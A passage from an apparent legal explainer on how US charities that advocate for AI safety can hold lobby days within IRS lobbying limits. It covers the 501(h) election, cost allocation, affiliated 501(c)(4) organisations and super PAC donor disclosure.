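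The brackets have also shrunk in real terms, which affects charities far below the cap. In 1976, a charity that spent $500,000 could use 20 percent of it for lobbying. A charity of the same size in real terms today spends $2.5 million and can use $275,000 of it, or 11 percent.

The cap restricts the largest charities most. After electing, a charity with a budget of $100 million may spend only 1 percent of it, or $1 million, on lobbying. Under the default test, the 5 percent rule of thumb suggests a limit of $5 million, although no court has approved such a figure for a charity of that size. The two limits are equal at a budget of $20 million, and above that the rule of thumb allows more. Manny notes that large charities may be able to lobby more without the election, and the Florida Nonprofit Alliance's *501(h) Election* gives its members similar advice.

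Large charities seem to avoid the election. GAO's *Lobbying Expenses* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, found only one charity that had reported more than $1 million of lobbying in its latest return, and that charity had not made the election. In the 2016–2019 filings that Faulk and colleagues analyzed, the median electing charity spent $10,394 a year on lobbying, while the median for other charities that lobbied was $4,688. Yet the charities that had not elected spent more in total ($244 million against $227 million), despite being slightly fewer. A few very large lobbying budgets among them would explain this.

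### How many charities elect

Very few charities make the 501(h) election. Manny reports that 12,795 had done so by the fall of 2009, less than 1.3 percent of the public charities then listed. Berry (2020), in *Expanding Nonprofit Advocacy*, put the share at about 2.5 percent of all 501(c)(3) organizations. Faulk and colleagues counted 5,200 electing charities in the 2016–2019 filings, about 1.3 percent of the public charities that file a full annual return. Their count is lower than Manny's, probably because it covers only charities that reported lobbying expenses. It also leaves out hospitals, universities and charities that filed on paper.

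Most charities that have not elected report no lobbying for either rule to limit. This helps explain these numbers, which Manny finds "curious" given how favorable the limits are. In the same filings, only 10,233 charities reported lobbying expenses, and about half of them had elected, up from about a third in 1993 and 35 percent in filings from around 2003.

That still leaves roughly 5,000 charities that lobby under the default test. Some are large enough to be better off under it, but many of the others probably haven't elected because they don't know the rules. In a 2022 survey of 2,282 charities, Faulk and colleagues found that only 32 percent knew they could support or oppose federal legislation, down from 54 percent in a similar survey in 2000. *Bounded Rationality* (Faulk, Kim and MacIndoe, 2025) used the same survey to score charities on ten yes-or-no questions about what the law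 permits. The average score was 53 percent, about what guessing would produce. Charities that had elected scored 15 points higher than otherwise similar ones, but it is unclear whether the knowledge or the election came first. Leaders who know the rules may be more likely to elect, and a charity that elects has a reason to learn them.

Grasse, Ward and Miller-Stevens (2021), in *To Lobby or Not to Lobby?*, used tax filings from 2003 and found that charities that relied on public donations were more likely to elect, while those that relied on government grants were less likely to. Charities' lobbying spending was also consistent with strategic use of the election, which suggests that some choose their test deliberately. Harris, Leece and Neely (2017), in *Nonprofit lobby expense reporting*, found some evidence that charities underuse the lobbying options the tax code gives them. Manny mainly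 blames the complexity of the rules.

Manny and Berry would both make the dollar limits the default. Berry thinks the IRS could do this on its own authority, but this is doubtful because the statute applies the limits only to charities that have elected them. Berry's fallback, offering the choice on the application for charitable status, looks much easier.

### Whether electing has a cost

Nonprofit associations often recommend the election to almost all charities. Besides the milder penalties, the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits points to a simpler annual return, because charities that elect report how much they spend on lobbying, while other charities that lobby must describe their activities in detail. Some charities worry that electing will attract an audit, but according to Berry, the IRS does not audit these charities more often than others.

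The election involves a little paperwork. A charity has to track what it spends on lobbying and record the grassroots part separately. When the IRS issued the detailed rules in 1990, it estimated that this recordkeeping would take an average of four hours a year.

The grassroots ceiling is a more serious drawback. The default test has no separate limit for appeals to the public, while the election limits spending on them to 5 percent of a charity's budget, and less once the charity spends more than $500,000. A charity with a $5 million budget may spend $400,000 on lobbying in total, but only $100,000, or 2 percent of its budget, on grassroots lobbying. If it lobbies almost entirely through mass appeals, it may be able to spend more under the default test's 5 percent rule of thumb. However, many public messages don't count as lobbying under the election's narrower definitions.

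None of this matters much to a small charity that wants to hold a lobby day. Most of its lobbying spending would probably go to direct lobbying, its limit would be 20 percent of its budget, and its volunteers' time would not count toward that limit, so staying under the default test would be hard to justify. For a charity that spends more than about $20 million a year, the choice depends on how much it wants to spend on lobbying. If that is well under $1 million, electing is probably worthwhile for the certainty. If it is $3 million, electing would mean a tax of $500,000 every year and, before long, the loss of its exemption.

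## What counts as lobbying, and what a lobby day costs against the limit

If a charity has made the 501(h) election, only spending that meets the legal definition of lobbying counts against its dollar limit. The current definition is in a Treasury regulation, *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR). It excludes much of what an AI safety group might say on Capitol Hill, including a request for a treaty that the US government has not begun to negotiate.

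### Specific legislation, a view and a call to action

A message to a lawmaker or a lawmaker's staff counts against the limit as direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and expresses a view on it. Some messages to executive officials and to the public also count, under separate rules.

Specific legislation includes any bill already before a legislature and any specific proposal that the charity supports or opposes, even if no one has introduced it. In one of the regulation's examples, a newsletter reports that another state has passed a certain law and urges readers to ask their own legislators for the same. This is lobbying even though there is no bill yet. In another, a pamphlet asks readers to send their legislators a coupon that reads "I support a drug-free America". The pamphlet is not lobbying because people do not associate the phrase with any one of the several drug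 bills pending. By the same reasoning, "make AI safe" is a slogan, while a call for a federal license to train the largest models is probably a specific proposal.

Some charities wanted a narrower rule that would cover only bills about to be introduced. The IRS refused in 1990, saying that lawmakers often fight over a proposal long before anyone introduces it and that effective lobbying may keep it from being introduced.

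Under the regulation, a charity's request also has to concern legislative action to count as lobbying, which means introducing, amending, passing, defeating or repealing a bill, resolution or similar measure. One of the first requests that PauseAI US gave its volunteers in April 2026 was for public statements about the risk of extinction. Asking a senator to make such a statement is not lobbying under this definition, but asking the senator to sponsor a nonbinding resolution with the same words is.

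For grassroots lobbying, the message must also encourage members of the public to act. It can do this in four ways:

- telling them to contact a lawmaker
- giving a lawmaker's address, phone number or similar details
- supplying a petition, postcard or similar material to send
- identifying a lawmaker who will vote on the bill as opposed, undecided, the reader's own representative or a member of the committee that will consider it

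Naming a bill's main sponsor to identify the bill does not count as a call to action. A charity can therefore publish an article of any length, to any number of readers, that praises a pending bill and says Congress should pass it, as long as the article contains no call to action.

The IRS proposed a much broader definition of lobbying in 1986 and received more than 10,000 written comments. In 1988 it issued a revised proposal, which added the requirement of a call to action, and received fewer than 100. The IRS itself called the final standard "very lenient".

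A special rule applies to paid advertising in the two weeks before a legislature or committee votes on a highly publicized bill. An advertisement is then presumed to be grassroots lobbying if it takes a position on the bill's general subject and either mentions the bill or urges people to contact lawmakers about the subject. The rule covers television, radio, billboards, and general newspapers and magazines. This list dates from 1990 and does not mention online advertising.

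### A treaty, a bill and a briefing

Under the dollar limits, a treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation only once the president's representative begins negotiating the US position with the other prospective parties. If volunteers ask a senator to support a global treaty halting frontier AI development before those negotiations begin, the request is not lobbying and none of its cost counts toward the limit.

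The charity has the better argument, although no example in the regulation addresses the point. The IRS could object that the charity supports a specific proposal, and that specific proposals count even before anyone introduces them. But then the start of negotiations would make no difference, and the regulation's mention of it would serve no purpose.

The charity would still have to word its requests carefully. Asking the senator to sponsor a resolution urging the president to open talks is lobbying, because resolutions are legislation. The charity would also have to keep track of whether talks have begun. Once they have, every later request to support the treaty counts as lobbying, and the regulation has no exception for a charity that did not know they had begun.

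The treaty rule affects only how spending is measured. A charity devoted to obtaining a treaty could have no spending that counts toward its dollar limit and still face the argument that it is an action organization.

Asking a senator's staff to support a named bill is direct lobbying. If volunteers ask them to back the AI Risk Evaluation Act on a charity's behalf, the charity must count what it spent on the meeting. Under the election, a group with PauseAI US's list of requests would use up part of its limit by asking for this bill, even though the bill is already in the Senate and is a more moderate request than a worldwide halt. Asking for the halt would not count against the limit.

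Many meetings would include both requests, so the charity also needs a rule for dividing costs. When a communication has both a lobbying message and another genuine purpose, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) generally requires the charity to count every part that is on "the same specific subject" as the lobbying message. That includes the background to the bill and the problem it addresses. In one example, an organization mails two pages on the shortage of child care and a third asking readers to support a child care bill, and all three pages count. The IRS kept this strict rule because it thought that a looser one, combined with the lenient definition of grassroots lobbying, could almost eliminate the limit.

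Under this rule, twenty minutes of a meeting spent on the dangers of advanced AI, followed by five on a bill to evaluate those dangers, would probably count as twenty-five minutes of lobbying. The charity could try to exclude time spent on an unrelated request, but a request for a treaty to halt AI development is related to a bill on AI risk, so a cautious charity would count the whole meeting.

A general briefing on AI risk does not count as lobbying. The regulation exempts discussion of "broad social, economic, and similar problems", even with members of Congress while bills on the subject are pending. The exemption applies only if the speakers do not discuss the merits of a specific proposal or directly encourage anyone to take action on legislation. For example, an organization can give a state legislator a paper on the state's environmental problems without lobbying, as long as the paper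 takes no position on any bill.

Some advocacy groups run events that look a lot like lobby days but are meant to inform lawmakers. Alliance for Justice's *Health and Equity Advocacy Playbook for Health and Disability Rights* (2024) describes a three-day seminar in Washington, co-sponsored by the disability group The Arc, where people receive training and then meet members of Congress to educate them about disability issues. An earlier Alliance for Justice guide (2019) describes an advocacy day in Illinois with lobbying training, transportation, a box lunch and meetings with state lawmakers, and notes that whether the day was lobbying might depend on what people said in the meetings.

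A charity will struggle to keep sixty volunteers from lobbying. A Senate staffer who has just heard about the dangers of AI is likely to ask what they think of a particular bill, and a volunteer who answers "please vote for it" is lobbying. If the charity wants to count the day as a briefing, it has to train the volunteers not to answer that question, and its talking points should not mention the bill.

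### Research, advice and self-defense

The most useful of the other exceptions covers nonpartisan analysis, study or research. Despite the name, the analysis may take a side, but it must present the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion, and the charity must not direct it only at people who already agree.

In the regulation's pesticide examples, a report that sets out the advantages, disadvantages and costs of using pesticides qualifies even if it concludes that prompt legislation is necessary. A consultant's "fact sheet" on several pending bills does not qualify, because it leaves out the evidence against its conclusions. An organization that broadcasts a television program for each side within six months can qualify, but not if it shows its own side at 8:00 on a Thursday evening and the other side at 7:00 on a Sunday morning.

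A study can even name the undecided senators on the relevant committee without losing the exemption, as long as it doesn't tell readers to write to them.

An AI policy institute could therefore publish a study that gives the best case against a licensing bill but concludes that Congress should pass it. Delivering copies to every Senate office wouldn't make it lobbying. Volunteers' talking points usually would count as lobbying, because a page of reasons to support a bill tends to be one-sided.

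A charity that uses its earlier research in a grassroots campaign may have to count the cost of that research as lobbying. Suppose a charity spends $5,000 on a balanced report about a bill, does not distribute it, and two months later mails it to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact Congress. The full cost of the report then counts as grassroots spending, along with the mailing. If the charity had first sent the report to universities and newspapers, as widely as groups normally distribute such work, only the cost of the mailing would count. The rule applies only to money spent in the six months before the later use, and only when that use is grassroots lobbying. If volunteers give an old report to a senator's staff, the cost of writing it does not become direct lobbying spending.

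Under the exception for technical advice, a charity may advise a legislative body or committee without lobbying, even on the merits of a bill, but only if the body or committee asked in writing. A request from one senator is not enough. A commenter on the draft rules asked the IRS to relax both conditions, and the IRS replied in 1990 that the statute required them. The exception can cover a charity whose AI researchers testify at a committee's written invitation, but usually not one that answers a staffer's email about a bill.

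Charities may also lobby without limit in self-defense, on matters that could affect their existence, their powers and duties, their tax exemption or the deductibility of gifts to them, and may propose legislation on these subjects. An AI safety charity could use this exception to fight a bill that would take away its tax exemption, but not to lobby on a bill about AI companies, however much that bill mattered to its mission. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025) add that the exception does not cover bills that would affect only the scope of a charity's future activities.

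### Regulators, the White House and local boards

Executive agencies and courts are not legislative bodies, so a charity can usually press them for action without using up any of its lobbying limit. In one of the regulation's examples, a state passes a law on licensing day care, and a week later an organization sends the responsible agency detailed proposed rules. This is not lobbying, and neither is a letter asking a member of Congress to write to an agency about its proposed regulations.

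The second example suggests another kind of lobby day, where volunteers could ask their senators to write to the Commerce Department in favor of stricter rules on AI, under powers the department already has. The charity's spending on it would not count against its lobbying limit.

The exemption does not cover attempts to influence legislation through the executive branch. Talking to an executive official about legislation is direct lobbying if the official may help formulate the legislation and the main purpose of the conversation is to influence it. A pamphlet urging the public to ask the president to make a bill "a top legislative priority" is grassroots lobbying. A Senate vote on a president's nominee also counts as legislation, so spending on a campaign against a nominee for a post overseeing AI would count toward the limit.

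In local government, a city council is a legislative body, but school boards, zoning boards and similar special-purpose bodies are not, even if voters elect them. A charity would therefore be lobbying if it asked a city council for an ordinance against data centers, but not if it opposed a data center before a zoning board.

Ballot measures are an exception to the usual split between direct and grassroots lobbying. Because voters act as the legislature, an advertisement telling them to vote for a measure on AI is direct lobbying. Its cost counts toward the charity's total limit but not toward the lower grassroots limit. A measure becomes specific legislation as soon as the petition to put it on the ballot begins to circulate.

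### When volunteers count as members

A charity that asks the general public to contact Congress about a bill is doing grassroots lobbying. Asking only its own members counts as direct lobbying, because members are legally considered part of the organization, according to a guide by NLIHC, a housing advocacy group.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a member is anyone who pays dues or gives more than a nominal amount of money or time. A small category of honorary and life members also qualifies. A member of one charity in an affiliated group counts as a member of all of them, which helps a national organization with separately incorporated chapters.

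The regulation does not say how much time is nominal. Helping run a local group for several months surely makes someone a member, but only signing up for a free newsletter does not. Someone who answered an advertisement last week and has done nothing yet probably isn't a member either, although a weekend of training may be enough to make them one.

The effect of a message to members about a bill depends on what it asks them to do:

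| Message sent only to members | How the charity counts it |
|---|---|
| Explains and supports the bill, without asking for action | Not lobbying |
| Asks members to contact lawmakers | Direct lobbying |
| Asks members to get nonmembers to contact lawmakers | Grassroots lobbying |

For all of these, the bill must be of direct interest to the charity and its members. The first kind of message may also list the undecided senators, though the same list would turn a one-sided appeal to the general public into grassroots lobbying.

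A charity has to split the cost of a written message that goes mostly, but not only, to its members. Suppose it spends $2,000 on a mailing that asks readers to write to Congress about a bill. Three quarters of the recipients are members, and none of the others subscribes to its publications. If the charity can reasonably attribute half of the cost to educating members, it counts the other $1,000 as lobbying, with $750 direct and $250 grassroots. In one of the regulation's examples, an organization counted only the two lines, out of 200, that told readers to contact their legislators, which is an unreasonable allocation under the regulation.

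### A budget for one lobby day

A hypothetical AI safety charity spends $300,000 a year and has made the 501(h) election. Its lobbying limit is $60,000, of which at most $15,000 may go to grassroots lobbying. It brings sixty volunteers to Washington for a day of training and a day of meetings, and in every meeting they ask for support for a named bill. All sixty have already given the charity enough time or money to count as members.

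| Item | Cost | Type of lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $12,000 | Direct |
| Training | $4,000 | Direct |
| Travel grants | $9,000 | Direct |
| Printing | $1,000 | Direct |
| Overhead | $3,000 | Direct |
| **Direct lobbying** | **$29,000** | |
| Advertising to recruit the public | $6,000 | Grassroots |
| **All lobbying** | **$35,000** | |

Staff time includes booking appointments, writing talking points and preparing volunteers, as well as any time spent in the meetings. The Collective Impact Forum says in a question-and-answer guide that staff time spent organizing a lobby day counts against the limit, though volunteers' time does not. The charity must include benefits and deferred pay along with salaries.

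The travel grants count because the charity must record out-of-pocket costs that employees or others incur on its behalf for direct lobbying. The overhead in the budget is the event's share of expenses such as rent and accounting. If the charity spends $200,000 on payroll and $50,000 on overhead, the event's $12,000 of staff time is 6 percent of payroll, and 6 percent of the overhead is $3,000. Other reasonable methods would give somewhat different figures.

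The advertising is grassroots lobbying because it tells the public about a bill, supports it and asks people to come to Washington to press for it. The charity can leave out the cost of any part that only describes its general work or invites people to join, as in an example about a newspaper advertisement for nuclear submarines. If the charity instead advertised a weekend on AI risk without mentioning the bill, the advertisement would not meet the definition of grassroots lobbying, though the IRS might argue that its cost was part of preparing for the meetings and therefore counted as direct lobbying.

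After the event, the charity has $25,000 of its total limit left, and it may spend up to $9,000 of that on grassroots lobbying. Repeating the day without advertising would bring its lobbying spending to $64,000. If its annual spending stayed at $300,000, it would be $4,000 over the limit and owe $1,000 in tax. Without any advertising, it could hold both days for $58,000 and owe no tax.

How to classify the training is the least certain part of this budget. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity trains unpaid volunteers to go door to door collecting signatures on petitions to legislators. The charity must count the cost of recruiting and training them as grassroots lobbying, because it is encouraging them to take action on a bill. The example assumes that the rules for members do not apply.

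If the sixty lobby-day volunteers were strangers to the charity, the IRS could apply the same reasoning to their training. Counting the $4,000 for training as grassroots spending would bring the grassroots total to $10,000, still below the ceiling. If the IRS also counted half of the staff time, reasoning that employees had spent it preparing the volunteers, the total would be $16,000, and the charity would owe $250 in tax on the excess.

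The charity could fairly reply that door-to-door volunteers persuade the public, whereas these volunteers speak to lawmakers on its behalf, so their training prepares them for direct lobbying. Under the regulation, the charity could also divide the cost of a mixed communication if it showed that the main purpose was direct lobbying. But it is easier to avoid the argument by recruiting people who are already active, or by having newcomers volunteer on something else first.

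### Why unpaid time and self-paid fares cost nothing

The budget excludes the sixty volunteers' 960 unpaid hours because the charity spends nothing on them. It would also exclude any train tickets the volunteers bought themselves, so if they all paid their own fares, direct lobbying spending would fall from $29,000 to $20,000.

The regulation's door-to-door example confirms this. The volunteers are not reimbursed for their time or expenses, and their costs are neither lobbying nor exempt purpose expenditures by the charity. The fares therefore do not raise the charity's limit either. Volunteers also cannot deduct these out-of-pocket costs from their taxable income.

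If an employee joins the meetings during paid hours, the charity must count that time against its lobbying limit, even if it calls the employee a volunteer. It must also count any part of a volunteer's fare that it pays.

This means the dollar limit does little to restrict how many people attend. A hundred more volunteers who paid their own way would add some staff time and printing to the charity's lobbying spending, but nothing for the days they spent in Washington. The cost of organizing them would probably strain the charity's budget before it reached the limit in tax law.

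### A protest on the same trip

None of the regulation's examples of direct or grassroots lobbying is about a protest, so a charity has to apply the general definitions to the speeches and signs. A rally that calls for a halt to AI development, or for a treaty that the US government is not negotiating, does not refer to specific legislation, so its cost does not count against the limit.

Suppose instead that the charity spends $2,000 on signs and a sound system for a rally in favor of the bill. If a speaker tells passersby to call their senators, the rally counts as grassroots lobbying, and the charity's grassroots total rises from $6,000 to $8,000. If nobody asks the public to act, and the signs do not name the lawmakers who will vote on the bill, the rally does not count as grassroots lobbying.

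The event might still be direct lobbying, because the charity is holding it outside the Capitol so that lawmakers will notice. When a communication is both direct and grassroots, the whole cost counts as grassroots unless the charity shows that its main purpose was to reach lawmakers directly. That would be hard to show for an event in a public place with reporters present. The charity in the example has room under its ceiling, so counting the whole $2,000 as grassroots is safest.

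A rally on the same afternoon as the meetings does not change how the charity counts the meetings, but the charity should record the costs of each event separately. If a bus carries volunteers to both, its cost is shared between them.

### The same event without the election

If the charity never filed the one-page election form, it must meet the default substantial-part test and cannot rely on any of the definitions above. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Application of the expenditure test to expenditures to influence legislation; introduction* provides that this test applies "without regard to" the rules for charities that have elected.

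To compare the two, assume the charity has two full-time employees who together work 4,000 hours a year and spend 240 of those hours on the lobby day.

| | With the election | Under the default test |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $35,000 of a $60,000 limit | About 12% of annual spending, with no fixed limit |
| Volunteers' 960 hours | Do not count | Count, bringing lobbying to about 24% of all hours |
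| Recruitment advertising | Subject to the $15,000 grassroots ceiling | No separate ceiling |
| Request for a treaty not under negotiation | Not lobbying | Probably lobbying |

The 24 percent figure is the 240 staff hours plus the 960 volunteer hours, divided by 4,960 total hours. Even the 12 percent figure is more than twice the common rule of thumb. The same spending is well within the legal limit if the charity makes the election, but otherwise the charity could not be confident of keeping its exemption.

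Under the IRS instructions, a charity that has not made the election must include volunteers' work in the detailed description of lobbying in its annual return, even if that work cost nothing. The charity would therefore have to describe its sixty volunteers' meetings and any protest for the bill.

The default test also covers more of what the charity publishes. Political Law Briefing's *Lobbying*, a guide by the law firm Venable, lists documents that advocate specific legislative action as counting under that test, and notes that disclosure law has yet another definition. An article praising a bill would probably count under the default test, even though it doesn't count toward the dollar limit.

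The election and the default test differ most for a lobby day devoted only to a treaty. With the election, the charity could spend the same $35,000 asking for a treaty that nobody is negotiating and report no lobbying from the event. Under the default test, the IRS could argue that the entire event was lobbying, because the Tenth Circuit's decision in *Christian Echoes* counted appeals about treaties as attempts to influence legislation. The election loses this advantage once negotiations begin, but the charity would still have its $60,000 limit.

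## Affiliated 501(c)(4) organizations

A charity that wants to lobby beyond its limit can set up a 501(c)(4) organization to do the additional lobbying. The two may share a purpose, an office and most of their staff. The 501(c)(4) must pay for its lobbying with money that donors have not deducted from their taxes, apart from any grants the charity makes to it within the charity's own limit. A group can also be a 501(c)(4) without an affiliated charity, which suits some AI safety groups better.

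### What the form allows

A 501(c)(4) may spend its whole budget on lobbying if the lobbying serves its social welfare purpose. For tax purposes, a 501(c)(4) holding a lobby day can name any bill and need not separate direct from grassroots lobbying or work out which volunteers are members.

A 501(c)(4) also avoids the problem a charity faces when its aim can be achieved only through legislation. Fei and Gorovitz (2019), in *Practitioner Perspectives on Using § 501(c)(4) Organizations for Charitable Lobbying*, describe a fund that Bob Dole and Newt Gingrich, then the Republican leaders in Congress, formed to support a commission on tax reform. The fund presented its work as study and research. In 1998 a federal appeals court agreed with the IRS that the fund was an action organization, because it was promoting a flat tax that only legislation could introduce. The decision makes it harder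 to dismiss the IRS's 1962 ruling on the single tax as outdated. A group that exists to obtain a treaty halting AI development would face the same argument if it were a charity, but not if it were a 501(c)(4).

A 501(c)(4) may also support or oppose candidates, as long as this is not its primary activity. The exact limit is unclear. The IRS considers money, staff and volunteer time, and the use of buildings and equipment. Fei and Gorovitz read the regulation as permitting up to 49 percent of a group's efforts. But in a 2024 case about a health care organization, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit applied a test that sounds stricter, under which a 501(c)(4) may have no substantial purpose other than social welfare.

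Chung notes that some courts have treated the two tests as interchangeable and that few cases apply either one to campaign work. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013 but did not finish them after receiving a record number of comments, and Congress has since barred it from spending money on new rules. A group that spends 40 percent of its budget on elections is therefore taking a real risk.

### What it gives up

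The main disadvantage of a 501(c)(4) is that donors cannot deduct their gifts, and the organization has to tell them so when it asks for money. Private foundations rarely fund 501(c)(4)s. Fei and Gorovitz find that these organizations tend to rely on many small gifts, because small donors care less about the deduction.

Federal law also bars a 501(c)(4) that lobbies from receiving federal grants and loans, which matters to a group that hopes for government money for AI safety research. Schadler and Ratliff (2024) note in *The Connection*, a legal guide to running affiliated nonprofits, that a federal student loan forgiveness program generally covers employees of charities but not of 501(c)(4)s. This is one reason for affiliated organizations to put shared staff on the charity's payroll.

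### Setting up the pair

The Center for AI Safety, a charity that works on the risks of advanced AI, has a 501(c)(4) counterpart, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which describes itself as a nonpartisan advocacy organization. Its priorities include American chip manufacturing, the security of computing power and the prevention of malicious uses of AI. It brings lawmakers together with engineers and security experts, and it educates policymakers on how to test AI systems. A charity could do much of that without lobbying, but the Action Fund can also ask lawmakers to vote a particular way on a bill without using up the charity's lobbying limit.

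The IRS has long accepted affiliations between charities and 501(c)(4) organizations. Mayer (2024) writes in *Nonprofit Corporations & Politics* that the IRS does not treat the affiliate's lobbying as the charity's if the two divide shared costs reasonably and neither pays for anything it could not lawfully do itself. The charity also cannot be directly affiliated with a political organization, meaning one that exists mainly to influence elections.

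The first step is to create a separate legal entity, normally a corporation. The new entity needs its own bylaws, taxpayer number and bank account, and must notify the IRS within 60 days of forming. It can apply for formal recognition of its tax exemption, but it doesn't have to.

The second step is to choose the affiliate's board, which can legally have the same members as the charity's. Schadler and Ratliff see little risk in this if the affiliate only lobbies. If it also campaigns for candidates, they recommend that most of the charity's directors not serve on the affiliate's board. In either case, each board must hold its own meetings and keep its own minutes, though the same people can meet as one board, adjourn, and then meet as the other.

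A charity that keeps too much distance from its affiliate can lose control of it. Fei and Gorovitz have seen this happen to charities that were too worried about overlapping boards, and that then had to form a replacement. They usually advise a charity to keep the power to appoint and remove at least a majority of the affiliate's directors, but to choose mostly people who are not the charity's own directors, officers or employees. Those outsiders can approve deals between the two organizations without divided loyalties.

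The third step is a written agreement on sharing costs. The affiliate may give money freely to the charity, since a 501(c)(4) may pay for anything a charity does, but the charity may not give money freely to the affiliate. Schadler and Ratliff therefore advise the affiliate to overpay when a cost is hard to divide. Under their sample agreement, the charity sends detailed invoices, the affiliate pays within 30 days, and the charity may charge interest after 60. If the IRS later decides that the affiliate paid too little, the affiliate must make up the difference and cover any penalties.

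A charity and its affiliate may have similar names, as the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund do, but the public should be able to tell which one is acting. Fei and Gorovitz often have to train clients not to use "we" for both organizations, because the IRS could then attribute the affiliate's work to the charity.

Mayer contrasts this leniency with election law, under which spending that a group coordinates with a candidate usually counts as a contribution to the candidate, even though the candidate does not control the group. Whether tax law should be equally strict depends on why Congress limited charities' lobbying. If Congress only wanted to keep tax-deductible donations out of politics, separate accounts are enough. If it thought lobbying was inconsistent with charitable status, a close affiliate's lobbying should arguably count as the charity's own.

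The sparse record from 1934 gives some support to both views. In 2023 a House committee asked for public comment on the relationships between charities and 501(c)(4)s. But a stricter rule would probably require the Supreme Court to change its position, because later decisions endorsed Justice Blackmun's view in *Regan* that charities must be able to lobby through an affiliate. Justices Scalia and Thomas rejected that reading in a 2013 dissent.

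### One employee's week

Suppose a charity employee's pay and benefits cost $2,000 for a 40-hour week. The employee spends Monday to Wednesday writing a study of AI testing for the charity, and Thursday and Friday booking Senate appointments for the affiliate's lobby day.

The charity issues one paycheck for the whole week. The timesheet shows 24 hours for the charity and 16 for the affiliate, so the affiliate owes 40 percent of the cost, or $800.

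The sample agreement allocates rent and other overhead according to the affiliate's share of all program staff hours. If the charity's five program employees work a total of 200 hours a week, and 16 of those hours are for the affiliate, the affiliate's share is 8 percent, or $120 of $1,500 in weekly overhead.

The affiliate also wants to email 4,000 of the charity's supporters about the lobby day. It must either rent the list at market value, which is $75 per thousand names in one of the guide's examples, or swap it for a list of equal value.

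| Item | Charity pays | Affiliate pays |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's pay and benefits | $1,200 | $800 |
| Rent and other overhead | $1,380 | $120 |
| Printing for the lobby day | $0 | $500 |
| Use of the charity's email list | $0 | $300 |
| **Total** | **$2,580** | **$1,720** |

The affiliate pays the printer directly and pays the charity $1,220 for everything else. None of the week's work on the lobby day counts toward the charity's lobbying limit. On Thursday and Friday, the employee should write to Senate offices in the affiliate's name, preferably from its email address.

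The arrangement depends on honest timesheets, and Fei and Gorovitz report that staff typically resist filling them in. Suppose the employee also spends four hours on Wednesday answering volunteers' questions about the lobby day but records the time as research. The charity has then paid $230 of the affiliate's costs ($200 in pay and $30 in overhead). This is a small problem if the work is lobbying, because the charity could have spent $230 on lobbying anyway and only needs to count it. If the employee had spent the four hours on the affiliate's work for a candidate, the charity would have broken the ban on campaigning, which applies to any amount.

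A shared website can cause the same trouble. In 2009 the IRS found that a charity had campaigned by hosting its affiliate's pages, which endorsed candidates, even though the affiliate had put its own name and logo on those pages and paid its share of the costs. A charity and an affiliate that lobby but don't endorse candidates can probably share a site safely, but an affiliate that endorses candidates should have its own.

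### Grants from the charity

A charity may give its affiliate grants restricted to specific purposes that a charity may pursue, but not general support, and it must get reports on how the affiliate spent the money. If a charity that has made the 501(h) election limits a grant to a project that involves no lobbying, such as a conference on AI testing, and keeps records to prove it, none of the money counts as lobbying. Schadler and Ratliff call this a controlled grant. The rules are less clear for charities under the default test, but a written ban on lobbying should have the same effect.

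A grant that the affiliate may use for lobbying counts toward the charity's limit, and a badly drafted one can count as grassroots lobbying, which has a lower ceiling. The charity in the earlier budget spent $35,000 of its $60,000 limit on a lobby day, including $6,000 on grassroots lobbying. If it gives its affiliate the remaining $25,000 under an agreement that allows at most $5,000 for grassroots lobbying and requires proof, it counts $5,000 as grassroots lobbying and $20,000 as direct lobbying. Its grassroots total is then $11,000, below its $15,000 ceiling.

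Without those terms, the charity must count the grant as grassroots lobbying, up to the amount the affiliate spends on grassroots lobbying. If the full $25,000 counts, the charity's grassroots total would be $31,000, or $16,000 over the ceiling, and it would owe $4,000 in tax.

Such a grant doesn't increase what the two organizations can spend on lobbying, because the charity could have spent the $25,000 itself. But it lets them spend the money later, because a charity's unused lobbying limit expires at the end of each tax year, while the affiliate can hold the money for as long as the grant agreement allows. Fei and Gorovitz suggest that charities use up their spare limit through such grants in quiet years. An AI safety charity could build up a reserve at its affiliate over several years, for the affiliate to spend when Congress takes up a major bill.

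### Money for political committees

A 501(c)(4) can also give money to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it acts independently of candidates. A super PAC must disclose its donors, but a 501(c)(4) usually does not have to, so the public learns only the name of the 501(c)(4) that gave the money. Such gifts count as campaign activity, which cannot be the 501(c)(4)'s primary activity. The organization may also owe tax on the gift, but only up to the amount of its net investment income, which is small for many advocacy groups.

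Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for safeguards on AI, funds three super PACs: one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one bipartisan. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* put its fundraising at more than $80 million by June 30, 2026, including $20 million in the previous ten days. The AI company Anthropic had given $20 million and, according to a person familiar with the matter, had not given more.

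The news site Transformer criticized the group for hiding where its election money came from. According to *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Anthropic was the 501(c)(4)'s only publicly known donor and had given its $20 million on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. Yet the 501(c)(4) had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, so that money must have come from other donors, whom the public could not identify. Six people had given to the super PACs directly, so their names were public. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000.

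Transformer thought this was awkward for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. It also compared the group unfavorably with its main opponent, Leading the Future, a super PAC that names its donors and takes money directly from backers such as the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future also funds its own 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors but does not work mainly on elections.

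Public First Action declined to comment on its donors, citing its general policy. A spokesman described its work as amplifying the public's demand for safeguards and accused opponents of regulation of trying to buy the election. Cohen told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard".

Cohen is right that funding super PACs without naming donors is common and legal, but that does not answer the criticism. Transformer itself conceded that disclosure by AI companies and by campaign donors serves different purposes, so the charge of hypocrisy is fairly weak. The stronger complaint is that voters cannot judge an advertisement about a candidate without knowing who paid for it, which applies to any group that funds super PACs this way. Public First Action could address this complaint by giving super PACs only money from donors who agree to be named.

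Anthropic's condition may have made it easier for the group to argue, under the tax rules, that campaigning was not its primary activity. If the group spent the $20 million on education and lobbying, the $5.5 million would be only about a fifth of the combined amount.

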